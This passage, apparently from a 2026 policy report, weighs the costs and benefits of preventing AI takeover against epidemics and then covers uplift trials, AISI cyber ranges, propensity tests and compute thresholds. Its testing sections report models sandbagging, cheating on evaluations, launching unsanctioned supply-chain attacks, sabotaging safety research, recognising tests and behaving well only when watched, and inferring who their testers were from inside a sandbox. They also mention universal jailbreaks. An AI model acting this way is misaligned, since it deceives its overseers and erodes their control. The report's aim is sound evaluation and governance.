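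Bostrom estimates how much would be lost if humanity went extinct. For simplicity, he supposes that people's lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that it makes no difference when a life happens or whether the person already exists. If the Earth supported a billion people for a billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10 million billion future lives (10<sup>16</sup>). Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. He leaves out the possibility of settling space, which would make the numbers far larger.

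Bostrom derives from this a rule he calls *maxipok*, under which people who want to help humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb and accepts that other moral goals exist.

This argument changes the comparison between the two programmes. The takeover programme lowers the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million. If the country would otherwise keep its present population for a billion years, with people living to 80, the programme saves about four billion lives in expectation, against 1,000 for the epidemic programme. At $13 million each, those lives would be worth several hundred times the world's yearly economic output. A value that economists worked out from smoke alarm sales cannot justify a budget that large.

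The takeover programme would rank first even if only two more generations as large as the present one followed, provided their lives counted fully. At an ordinary discount rate of 3 per cent a year, however, all future generations together add only about 140 lives to the programme's 340, and the epidemic programme still ranks higher. The discount rate would have to fall below about 0.6 per cent to reverse that order. The ranking therefore depends more on whether an official discounts future lives than on whether humanity has a million years left or a billion.

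### Would the future be that long?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts most of Bostrom's moral assumptions for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. *High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20 per cent, humanity can expect only about four more centuries. A programme that removes a tenth of this century's risk is then worth a tenth of a century of human life, and one that removes all of it is worth only one century, because people who survive this century face the same risk in the next.

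A high risk of extinction in every century shortens the future that prevention would protect. This can make prevention less valuable, although people who think extinction is very likely often treat the high risk as a reason to spend more on it.

Supposing that the danger will pass avoids this problem. Many writers who worry about extinction believe that humanity is in a "time of perils" and will be fairly safe if it survives. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01 per cent a century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries, but it is worth only three if the perils last 20 centuries. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. It makes sense for that person to put everything into surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and would do better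 to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom's "millionth of one percentage point" is a larger reduction in risk than it sounds, because humanity would need to survive ten million centuries to get the benefit. Even a 1-in-100-million chance of surviving that long would require keeping existential risk below about two in a million in every century.

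Thorstad also recalculates the cost of saving a year of life by spending $250 billion on biosecurity. One of the original estimates was $18 to $50. If the money reduces biological risk only in this century, and the total risk of extinction is 20 per cent per century, he finds that the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. He compares this with a benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities, which makes biosecurity look like a poor way to do good. But he notes that many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. A health ministry might therefore still pay for some of this work, even though a philanthropist should fund other causes.

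His last correction is for population, which the demographers he cites expect to peak this century and then decline. If fertility settles at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. The table applies the different assumptions about the future to the takeover programme. The epidemic programme saves 1,000 lives in every row, provided the population recovers after an epidemic.

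| Whose lives count | Expected lives the takeover programme saves each year |
|---|---|
| **Present citizens only** | 340 |
| **Future generations too, discounted at 3% a year** | About 480 |
| **Undiscounted, if 20–30 billion more people are born worldwide** | 1,200–1,600 |
| **Undiscounted, with a 20% risk of extinction every century** | About 2,200 |
| **Undiscounted, with a 1% risk every century** | About 43,000 |
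| **Undiscounted, with certain survival for a billion years** | About 4 billion |

Thorstad's corrections remove the astronomical numbers, but the takeover programme still ranks ahead of the epidemic programme. Under his more pessimistic assumptions, its lead is roughly two to one or less, and could disappear if an official has slightly overestimated what AI safety research will achieve.

Thorstad's critics reply that he is too confident about the future. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a blog post from December 2025, points out that his result holds only if there is almost no chance that humanity will ever bring the risk close to zero. On Thorstad's own numbers, even a 1 per cent chance that the perils end after two centuries, leaving a risk of 0.01 per cent per century, would make removing a tenth of this century's risk worth at least 1.6 centuries in expectation,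 16 times the value in his simple model. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to put the chance of surviving a billion years either very high or very low.

Thorstad responds to some of the reasons people give for expecting safety, such as growing wisdom or settling other planets, but he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the time of perils by managing the other risks. That is a large omission for anyone deciding about AI, because AI might cause extinction or make it much less likely afterwards.

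Some philosophers who care most about the distant future also reject maxipok. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues that the rule depends on possible futures being either very good or very bad, with little in between. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) say that futures vary more than that. If so, people can also improve the long-term future by influencing which values and institutions become permanent and who holds power. A government persuaded by Parfit might therefore spend some of its money on preventing a dictatorship from using AI to entrench itself, even if humanity would survive either way.

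### The case without future generations

Officials may not need to settle any of this. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on catastrophes, even if future people count for nothing. They consider disasters that would kill at least five billion people and take most of their probabilities from Toby Ord. He put the risk of existential catastrophe over a century at 10 per cent from AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics, and the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. Together these make about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. Such a disaster would kill at least five in nine people, so by these estimates the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

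They then propose a package of measures for the United States, including better protective equipment, vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Using the lowest official value of a life, $7 million, and discounting at 7 per cent for the full ten years, they value the benefit at $646 billion. About 80 per cent of that benefit would go to Americans already alive.

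These settings are deliberately cautious. Their best guess is that the package would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest number is the estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. They defend it by asking readers to imagine a vast number of worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar, but the estimate is a judgement that no trial supports. Under their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points.

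How hard that is depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is 1.85 per cent a decade, the package has to remove only about a thirtieth of it. If the risk is a tenth as large, which is closer to what many superforecasters believe, the package would have to remove a third, or about an eighth if a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 per cent. The case for the whole package is therefore strong if Ord is roughly right, but only plausible if the sceptics are right.

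The package also gives little guidance on how to divide money between the two framings. Biosecurity accounts for about 94 per cent of the itemised cost and AI for only $10 billion, or 3 per cent, although AI contributes more than half of the risk in the calculation. On the cautious settings, the AI work alone would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe this decade by 1 in 65,000, a threshold it would very easily meet if the research had any effect at all.

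The case for biosecurity can draw on a record of past events that the case for AI safety research lacks. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the yearly chance is about 1 per cent. Lowering it to 0.8 per cent would be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures they propose would cost. An official could approve those measures without believing any forecast about extinction.

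It is also uncertain how much society would have to give up for AI safety. Shulman and Thornley count spending on research, but a government that slowed AI development would also delay benefits such as new medical treatments, and that loss would not appear in its budget. Their method may also undervalue preventing an AI takeover. It counts only deaths, so preventing a takeover that killed no one would be worth nothing, whatever the value of a statistical life. Yet Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that people who study these risks worry at least as much about such outcomes as about extinction. Ord's 10 per cent includes these outcomes, but Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as a risk of mass death.

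Cost-benefit analysis can include values other than survival by counting what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. The US Justice Department did this when it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay for buildings that wheelchair users can enter. Shulman and Thornley suggest applying this method to refuges in which a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. If each American would pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Officials could also survey people on what they would pay to keep control of their own government.

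### What a democracy would accept

Shulman and Thornley reject Bostrom's kind of argument as a basis for government policy because it "overshoots". A government that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss would have reason to make people alive today accept almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, pay scientists in risky fields to do something else, and raise taxes while cutting pensions, medical care and the arts. Voters would soon remove a government that tried this, and Shulman and Thornley also think it would be wrong to impose such a policy on people who reject it.

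They believe governments would lose little by sticking to cost-benefit analysis. The most effective ways to prevent extinction, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, also save enough present lives to be worth their cost. Measures also overlap, so each one adds less when others are already in place. In their example, adopting either safer laboratories or pathogen monitoring would cut a 1 per cent risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point. Once a government has funded everything that passes a cost-benefit test, the remaining measures should therefore be expensive and fairly ineffective.

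The argument is persuasive for a government that spends very little, as most did when Shulman and Thornley estimated that the world spent less than $100 million a year on catastrophic AI risk. It becomes less certain as spending grows, and Britain alone has since allotted more than $100 million to AISI. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much extra risk a more ambitious policy could remove, and their graph of the overlap isn't to scale. If safe AI required a long and costly pause in development, the two policies could differ sharply.

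The two framings already lead to different priorities on nuclear weapons. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1 per cent. A government counting present lives would spend heavily on preventing such a war, while one concerned mainly with extinction would move some of that money to AI and pandemics.

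Cost-benefit analysis by a single country can also leave worthwhile measures unfunded. Shulman and Thornley describe a $1 trillion programme that would lower global risk by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimates, it would cost the United States more than it is worth to Americans, but a group of countries could split the cost and each gain more than it paid. This applies to both framings, since pathogens and runaway AI systems can cross borders.

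### When one disaster leads to another

So far, this section has treated the epidemic and the takeover as separate events. If a mass-casualty event can lead to an existential one, preventing the smaller disaster also lowers the risk of the larger. Bostrom thinks saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its effect on existential risk than for the lives themselves, although he adds that it could raise or lower that risk.

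Even a small chance that an epidemic eventually leads to extinction can change the choice between the two programmes in the illustration. The epidemic programme lowers the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. The takeover programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. If one epidemic in a thousand eventually led to extinction, the two programmes would prevent equal amounts of extinction risk. The epidemic programme would also save 1,000 present lives, so an official persuaded by Bostrom would choose it.

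A one-in-a-thousand chance that society never recovers is probably too high an estimate for an epidemic that kills a million people. The pandemics of 1918 and 2020 killed many more, and societies recovered within years. The estimate is more plausible for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity or destroys several governments.

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) explains how such a chain could work. It treats risk as the product of a hazard (such as a pathogen), people's vulnerability to it, and their exposure to it. Lesser disasters can weaken institutions until societies can no longer survive a shock they once would have. AI could contribute to this without taking over. The paper suggests that automated cyberattacks, propaganda and unemployment might leave countries too distrustful to cooperate against other dangers, and that AI surveillance could upset nuclear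 deterrence by revealing where weapons are hidden.

Disasters can also make people more careful. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 civil servants and others who work on AI or biotechnology policy. Several thought that governance improves only after a disaster. If they are right, an AI accident that people survive might lead governments to adopt controls that later prevent a takeover. The connection between the two kinds of catastrophe could then be weak or even negative, so officials shouldn't assume that every life saved from an epidemic lowers the risk of extinction.

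A smaller disaster could also do permanent damage without causing extinction. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question Parfit's premise that the population would recover. They compare three standard models of how many children people have. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population, so survivors have more land per person and raise larger families until numbers recover. In a model where social norms determine family size, survivors have no particular reason to have more children, so the loss can be permanent. It can also be permanent in the third model, where parents respond to wages and the cost of raising children, and the long-run loss can even be proportionally larger than the original one.

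If the population never recovers, the ranking of the two programmes changes again. An epidemic that kills a million of 340 million people would leave every later generation about 0.3 per cent smaller. Counting future generations then multiplies the benefits of both programmes by the same factor, so the epidemic programme keeps its lead of 1,000 to 340 however long the future lasts. The age of the victims would matter a great deal, because an epidemic that mostly killed old people would hardly affect the number of births.

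The death toll is therefore a poor guide to which mass-casualty events governments should spend extra to prevent for the sake of the distant future. A cyber-attack that killed a few thousand people but left governments unable to monitor or shut down advanced AI could do more to bring about an AI takeover than an epidemic that killed a million.

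## Choosing what to test

A government that has decided to pay for prevention still has to find out which AI models are dangerous and how. Officials worried about misuse need to know what a person could do with a model's help, while those worried about loss of control need to know what the model might do when nobody has told it to do harm.

Which tests to run depends mostly on what causes the harm. The severity of the harm affects how much testing is enough, since missing a danger is worse when nobody can recover from it.

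### Quizzing the model

The cheapest way to test for misuse is to ask a model questions that experts find hard and have a computer mark the answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists, even within their own specialities, on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. CAISI has begun to standardise such tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026 on draft practices meant to make results more valid, transparent and reproducible.

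A high score shows that the knowledge is in the model, but a novice may not be able to extract it. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Test questions also leak online. A few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two well-known tests posted in full, and a model could have been trained on the same pages.

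A low score may not show a model's full ability, because the model may be *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting this. It also found that letting AI agents use more computing power during a test changed both their measured ability and how fast AI seemed to be improving. An official who reads that a model "cannot" do something should therefore ask how much computing power the testers let it use.

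### Giving the model to novices

*Uplift* is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other tools such as a search engine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers who study human performance use the word more broadly, for any measurable improvement, whether or not the task is harmful.

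The design of uplift trials comes from medicine. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, called *arms*. Both arms can search the internet, but only one can use AI. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in results is probably due to the AI.

How much AI helps novices depends heavily on the task. Zhang and colleagues had 57 novices work on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so a study of novices can understate what the same model could do as an agent.

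Results from a real laboratory were far less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of Active Site's trial of 153 novices. AI didn't raise the share completing all three main tasks above the internet-only group's 6.6 per cent. The AI group did have more completions than the internet-only group on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. Their pooled estimate across all the tasks was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

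Even the top of that range is well below the 4.16 from the computer study, although both studies used models from about the same period. The people and tasks also differed, so the gap is not an exact measure of how much harder laboratory work is. But a minister who had seen only the computer study would have expected AI to help people in a laboratory much more than it did.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of something in between, the ability to plan an attack. Amazon staff and outside specialists ran the study, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Participants had little or no relevant training, and every scenario involved an attack meant to cause 100 or more casualties. Some participants planned with the model from the start. Others wrote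 a plan without it, then revised it with the model's help. This let the team measure separately how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

The graders sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but the team confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. A model can evidently match an expert's explanations without making novices much better at planning. Amazon had a commercial interest in finding little uplift, though the team made it harder to bias the result by deciding beforehand what would count as material. The study also assessed only written plans, and many people in the laboratory trial failed at the work that comes after planning.

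These three studies use different tasks, definitions of a novice and measures of success, so an official can't compare their results to tell how dangerous AI is becoming. CAISSI has started work on common methods. On 24 November 2026 it released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. Comments are open until 22 February, so American guidance on measuring uplift will still be provisional when 2027 begins.

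### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 20 per cent of novices can complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, and officials want to know whether a new model raises this to 30 per cent. Luck alone will make the two arms differ somewhat. The researchers therefore have to settle how often they are willing to raise a false alarm, usually 5 per cent of the time, and how likely they want to be to detect a real rise. The second number is the trial's *power*, and 80 per cent is a common choice. A standard formula then gives the number of people in each arm:

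n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The middle bracket measures how much results vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference the researchers hope to detect, so detecting a difference half as large takes nearly four times as many people.

| Rise in success that the trial should detect | Power | People in each arm |
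|---|---|---|
| **From 20% to 40%** | 80% | About 80 |
| **From 20% to 30%** | 80% | About 290 |
| **From 20% to 30%** | 95% | About 480 |
| **From 20% to 25%** | 80% | About 1,090 |
| **From 6.6% to 13.2%** | 80% | About 320 |

A trial with 290 people in each arm would be nearly four times the size of Active Site's. Hong and colleagues had planned for a much bigger effect, a rise from 18.8 to 40.4 per cent, and about 75 people in each arm would have given them a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. But so few novices succeeded in either arm that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the AI models gave no help, and somewhat better evidence that they didn't greatly increase what a novice could do.

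*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that 80 per cent power is too low when the harm could be catastrophic, because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. It recommends at least 95 per cent, which raises the number in the example from 290 to about 480 per arm. The argument gets stronger as the possible harm gets worse, so an official who thought a pathogen might end humanity would have reason to pay for an even larger trial.

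Such trials are already slow and expensive. Active Site's participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, more than 22,000 hours in all, and the results appeared six months after the last session. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that cost and time strictly limit how far such measurements can support continuing assessment of AI risk. A government can't run a large trial for every new model, but it could sensibly run one occasionally to check whether cheaper tests are still accurate.

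### Attacking a simulated network

Testers can study hacking much faster because the whole test environment can run on a computer. A *cyber range* is a simulated network on which a model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps and recover from its mistakes. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range so far, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research.

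AISI built a weak point into its earlier ranges for the model to find. For Zero Energy, it worked with the security firm SpecterOps and left no deliberate way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in without human help in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The headline gives the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. At the median price, all 12 runs would cost about $2,000, although AISI had first spent five months building the range.

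All 12 runs succeeded, and a result this consistent needs less data than the 580 people required in the earlier calculation. If the true success rate under these conditions were below 78 per cent, 12 successes in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. A single success also proves that a model can do something, but repeated failures don't prove that it can't, because the testers may not have given it enough time or the right tools.

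The conditions favoured the models in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets them out:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards against misuse for hacking that OpenAI applies to the public version.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if somebody had already got a foothold, though they had no passwords.
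- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search.

The models had no internet access, which probably made their task harder. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for their abilities. In the next version, it plans to test starting points inside and outside the network separately, which should show how much the setup error mattered.

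The most important limitation of AISI's test is probably that no security team defended the network. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by another outside tester, Irregular, reported that the model had a perfect average on smaller tasks in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting weaknesses. It scored only 52 per cent on evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas attacks on AISI's hardened network succeeded every time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two testers used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning, but they do suggest that AISI's next range should include defenders.

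### Watching what the model does unprompted

In every test described so far, someone asks the model for help or tells it to attack. A propensity test gives the model an ordinary task in a setting where it could also do something its operators wouldn't want, and counts how often it does. AISI has tested whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research they were supposed to be assisting with. It has also tested for unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker compromises a product or service that the real target relies on. In these simulations, GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

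Such tests are most useful for comparing models. The rate at which a model acts against its user's intentions depends on the scenario, and a tester could raise it by making the ordinary task impossible or the temptation stronger. A rise from one model to the next in the same scenario is harder to attribute to the test's design. AISI has been studying how a model's surroundings affect this rate, because testers can't judge it properly until they know what raises or lowers it.

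Tests of ability sometimes reveal propensity by accident. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. Cheating makes skill harder to measure, because a model that takes a shortcut may get credit for something it can't do. But it is also a finding in its own right for people interested in control, because nobody asked the models to cheat.

### What a clean record proves

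If a model goes through 3,000 propensity trials without a single bad act, its true rate of bad acts could still be above zero. A model that misbehaved once in every 1,000 trials on average would have a 99.9 per cent chance of behaving in each trial, and about a 5 per cent chance of behaving in all 3,000 (0.999^3000). Testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. When there are no bad acts, they can estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of trials.

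How reassuring that result is depends on how widely people use the model and how bad the act would be. A model that handled a million tasks a day could misbehave up to 1,000 times a day without contradicting the result. A company might accept that rate if the model were deleting the wrong file, but hardly anyone would accept it for attempts to escape human control. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without misbehaviour. The severity of the harm therefore strongly affects how much testing is enough, even though it barely affects which behaviour officials should test for.

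The arithmetic also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the model's real work. Testing three thousand variations on one scenario reveals little about a different one. Agents that can influence one another, as those in the Hugging Face attack did, may all misbehave at once.

A model that recognises a test breaks the assumption more thoroughly, because it may behave well only while it thinks people are checking. Suppose it recognises 2,700 of the 3,000 trials and behaves perfectly in all of them. Only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves when it believes nobody is testing it, and 300 clean trials limit the rate of misbehaviour to 1 in 100, ten times the limit from 3,000. If it recognises all 3,000, the perfect record puts no limit on what it does elsewhere, and running more trials doesn't help. The testers can't easily tell which of these situations they are in.

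Agents can learn a lot about who is testing them. In April, AISI reported that it put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI's summary doesn't suggest that the agent behaved any better as a result. But if an agent can name the organisation testing it, testers shouldn't assume that it believes their scenario is real work.

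A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. The British minister for AI pointed out that, before the summer's incidents, some developers had told their models they were in a simulation. A model that believes a target is imaginary may attack something it would otherwise leave alone. Tests could therefore overstate or understate the danger, although an official worried about takeover has more to fear from a dangerous model passing than from a harmless one failing.

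Testers can reduce the problem by making scenarios look more like real work, but they can't easily prove they have succeeded. Developers therefore also need to watch what models do in use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 report for AISI by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### A skill that matters to both

Both groups of officials worry about AI that can hack without human help, since the skill is as useful to a runaway AI agent as to a criminal. A model can reach "Critical", OpenAI's top risk level for cyber ability, by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. AISI says the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models at that level.

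A single range can therefore serve both purposes, but the two groups should read its results differently. Officials concerned with misuse need to know whether an attacker could get the same performance without AISI's help in switching off the safeguards. In February, AISI published an automated technique that produces *universal jailbreaks* against the best-defended systems. These jailbreaks get round a model's safeguards on many requests. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

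Better safeguards on the leading models may only delay misuse. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap stayed the same, people could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about June 2027, and nobody could stop them from removing its safeguards.

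Filters that stop users from getting help with hacking are less relevant to loss of control, because no user has to ask. Officials would want to know whether the model would ever mount such an attack unprompted, which Zero Energy wasn't designed to test. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, and in other simulations it attacked without permission more often than its predecessors. These results are more worrying together than separately, and an institute that ran only one of the tests would have missed either the model's capability or its unauthorized attacks.

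### Whose worst case?

In a misuse test, the adversary is a person and the model is a tool. The testers want the model to try as hard as it can, so they give it time, equipment and clear instructions. In a loss-of-control test, the model itself may be the adversary, and it may have reasons to mislead the testers. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, makes this distinction. It defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by AI agents that breaks their operator's rules or security measures. An action doesn't count if the operator or an attacker told the agent to do it.

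The difference also affects which number officials need. An average is informative about novices, because a government may face many of them. If 1,000 people attempted an attack and AI raised their success rate from 20 to 30 per cent, 100 more attacks would succeed. But an average hides how the most able people perform, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. Two-fifths of the participants given AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and a determined attacker would surely make fuller use of the tools. A trial of graduate biologists might find more uplift than a trial of beginners, or it might find less because the biologists already know more.

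For loss of control, the average matters much less. A developer may run a huge number of copies of one model, all with the same flaws. Even if the model behaves well 99.99 per cent of the time, officials need to know what it does in the remaining cases, because a failure rate gives the same weight to a deleted file as to a model copying itself to an outside server. Testers looking for takeover risk should therefore spend much of their time searching for the conditions that produce the worst behaviour, even if that search can't produce a percentage.

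### What testers can publish

Publishing the details of biological tests is risky, since an account of how one novice succeeded could help another. Active Site consulted an advisory board of specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security, which weighed the risks and authorised publication. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that safety institutes host a restricted archive in which researchers register their methods before starting. Independent reviewers could then check that researchers had kept to those methods without making them public.

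Publishing propensity tests carries less risk of helping terrorists. It is more likely to help later models recognise the scenarios, because developers train models on text from the internet. An institute could publish how often a model misbehaved and keep the scenarios private, but outsiders then couldn't check whether the scenarios were fair.

Secrecy therefore makes it harder to hold an institute to account for both kinds of testing. A government can at least show cleared experts the details of a biology test and expect the test to remain valid. A propensity test that leaked might need replacing, and the new results wouldn't be strictly comparable with the old ones.

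### When testing has to start

Members of the public can misuse a model only once they have access to it, so testing for misuse can usually wait until shortly before release, provided nobody steals the model first. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's safety documentation on 17 November. OpenAI says it then launched the model with tighter safeguards on riskier cyber requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access.

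Missing that deadline is worst for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. AISI has studied removing dangerous material from the training data of AI models that work on proteins, as a precaution. This was effective, but further training might undo it.

A model can get out of control before release, so testing for loss of control has to begin during training or before the developer's own staff start using the model. OpenAI now requires its models to pass an alignment evaluation, a check that they behave as intended, before internal use. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA also covers training and evaluation, but it is voluntary. A government institute that gets access a week before launch could do useful work on bioterrorism but still be too late to warn about an agent already out of control inside the company.

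Tests can also cause the harm they are meant to detect. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of them acted against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Before resuming most of its evaluations, it restricted that access and began to monitor tests as they ran. In November, the models attacking Zero Energy had no internet access, which made the test safer but withheld a tool that almost any real attacker would have.

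## Setting the threshold for oversight

Careful testing is too slow and expensive to do for every AI model, so governments need a rule for deciding which ones to examine. Most have chosen a *compute threshold*, a number of training operations above which a model comes under a law. They could instead use a *capability threshold*, which is based on how well a model performs in tests. A developer can calculate compute before training begins but can't test a model until it exists. Officials can therefore use either threshold if they wait until release, but only a compute threshold if they want to act before training.

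### Counting operations

Developers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and *tokens* are the words and parts of words in the training text. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so developers count only these "active" parameters.

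A model with 200 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens therefore takes:

6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The model would exceed the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the AI Act's extra duties for the most capable models would apply. It would not be a "frontier model" under California's SB 53, which sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Its developer would have to train it on more than 83 trillion tokens to exceed that threshold.

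The formula covers only *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it skills such as writing code. California also counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other material changes, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). But this list doesn't mention the compute a larger model uses to write training examples for a smaller one, so a company could build a capable small model whose official total leaves out much of the computing behind it.

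Lawmakers accepted such gaps because more compute has generally produced more capable models. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies. If a chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour to rent, training would cost about $140,000 at 10<sup>23</sup> operations, $14 million at 10<sup>25</sup> and $140 million at 10<sup>26</sup>.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would help determine what precautions the model needs. The filter can be fairly crude, because examining a harmless model is a much smaller mistake than overlooking a dangerous one, but it fails if dangerous models fall below the threshold.

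### The numbers governments chose

| Rule | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | In force |
| **California's SB 53** | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later training | In force |
| **New York's amended RAISE Act** | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
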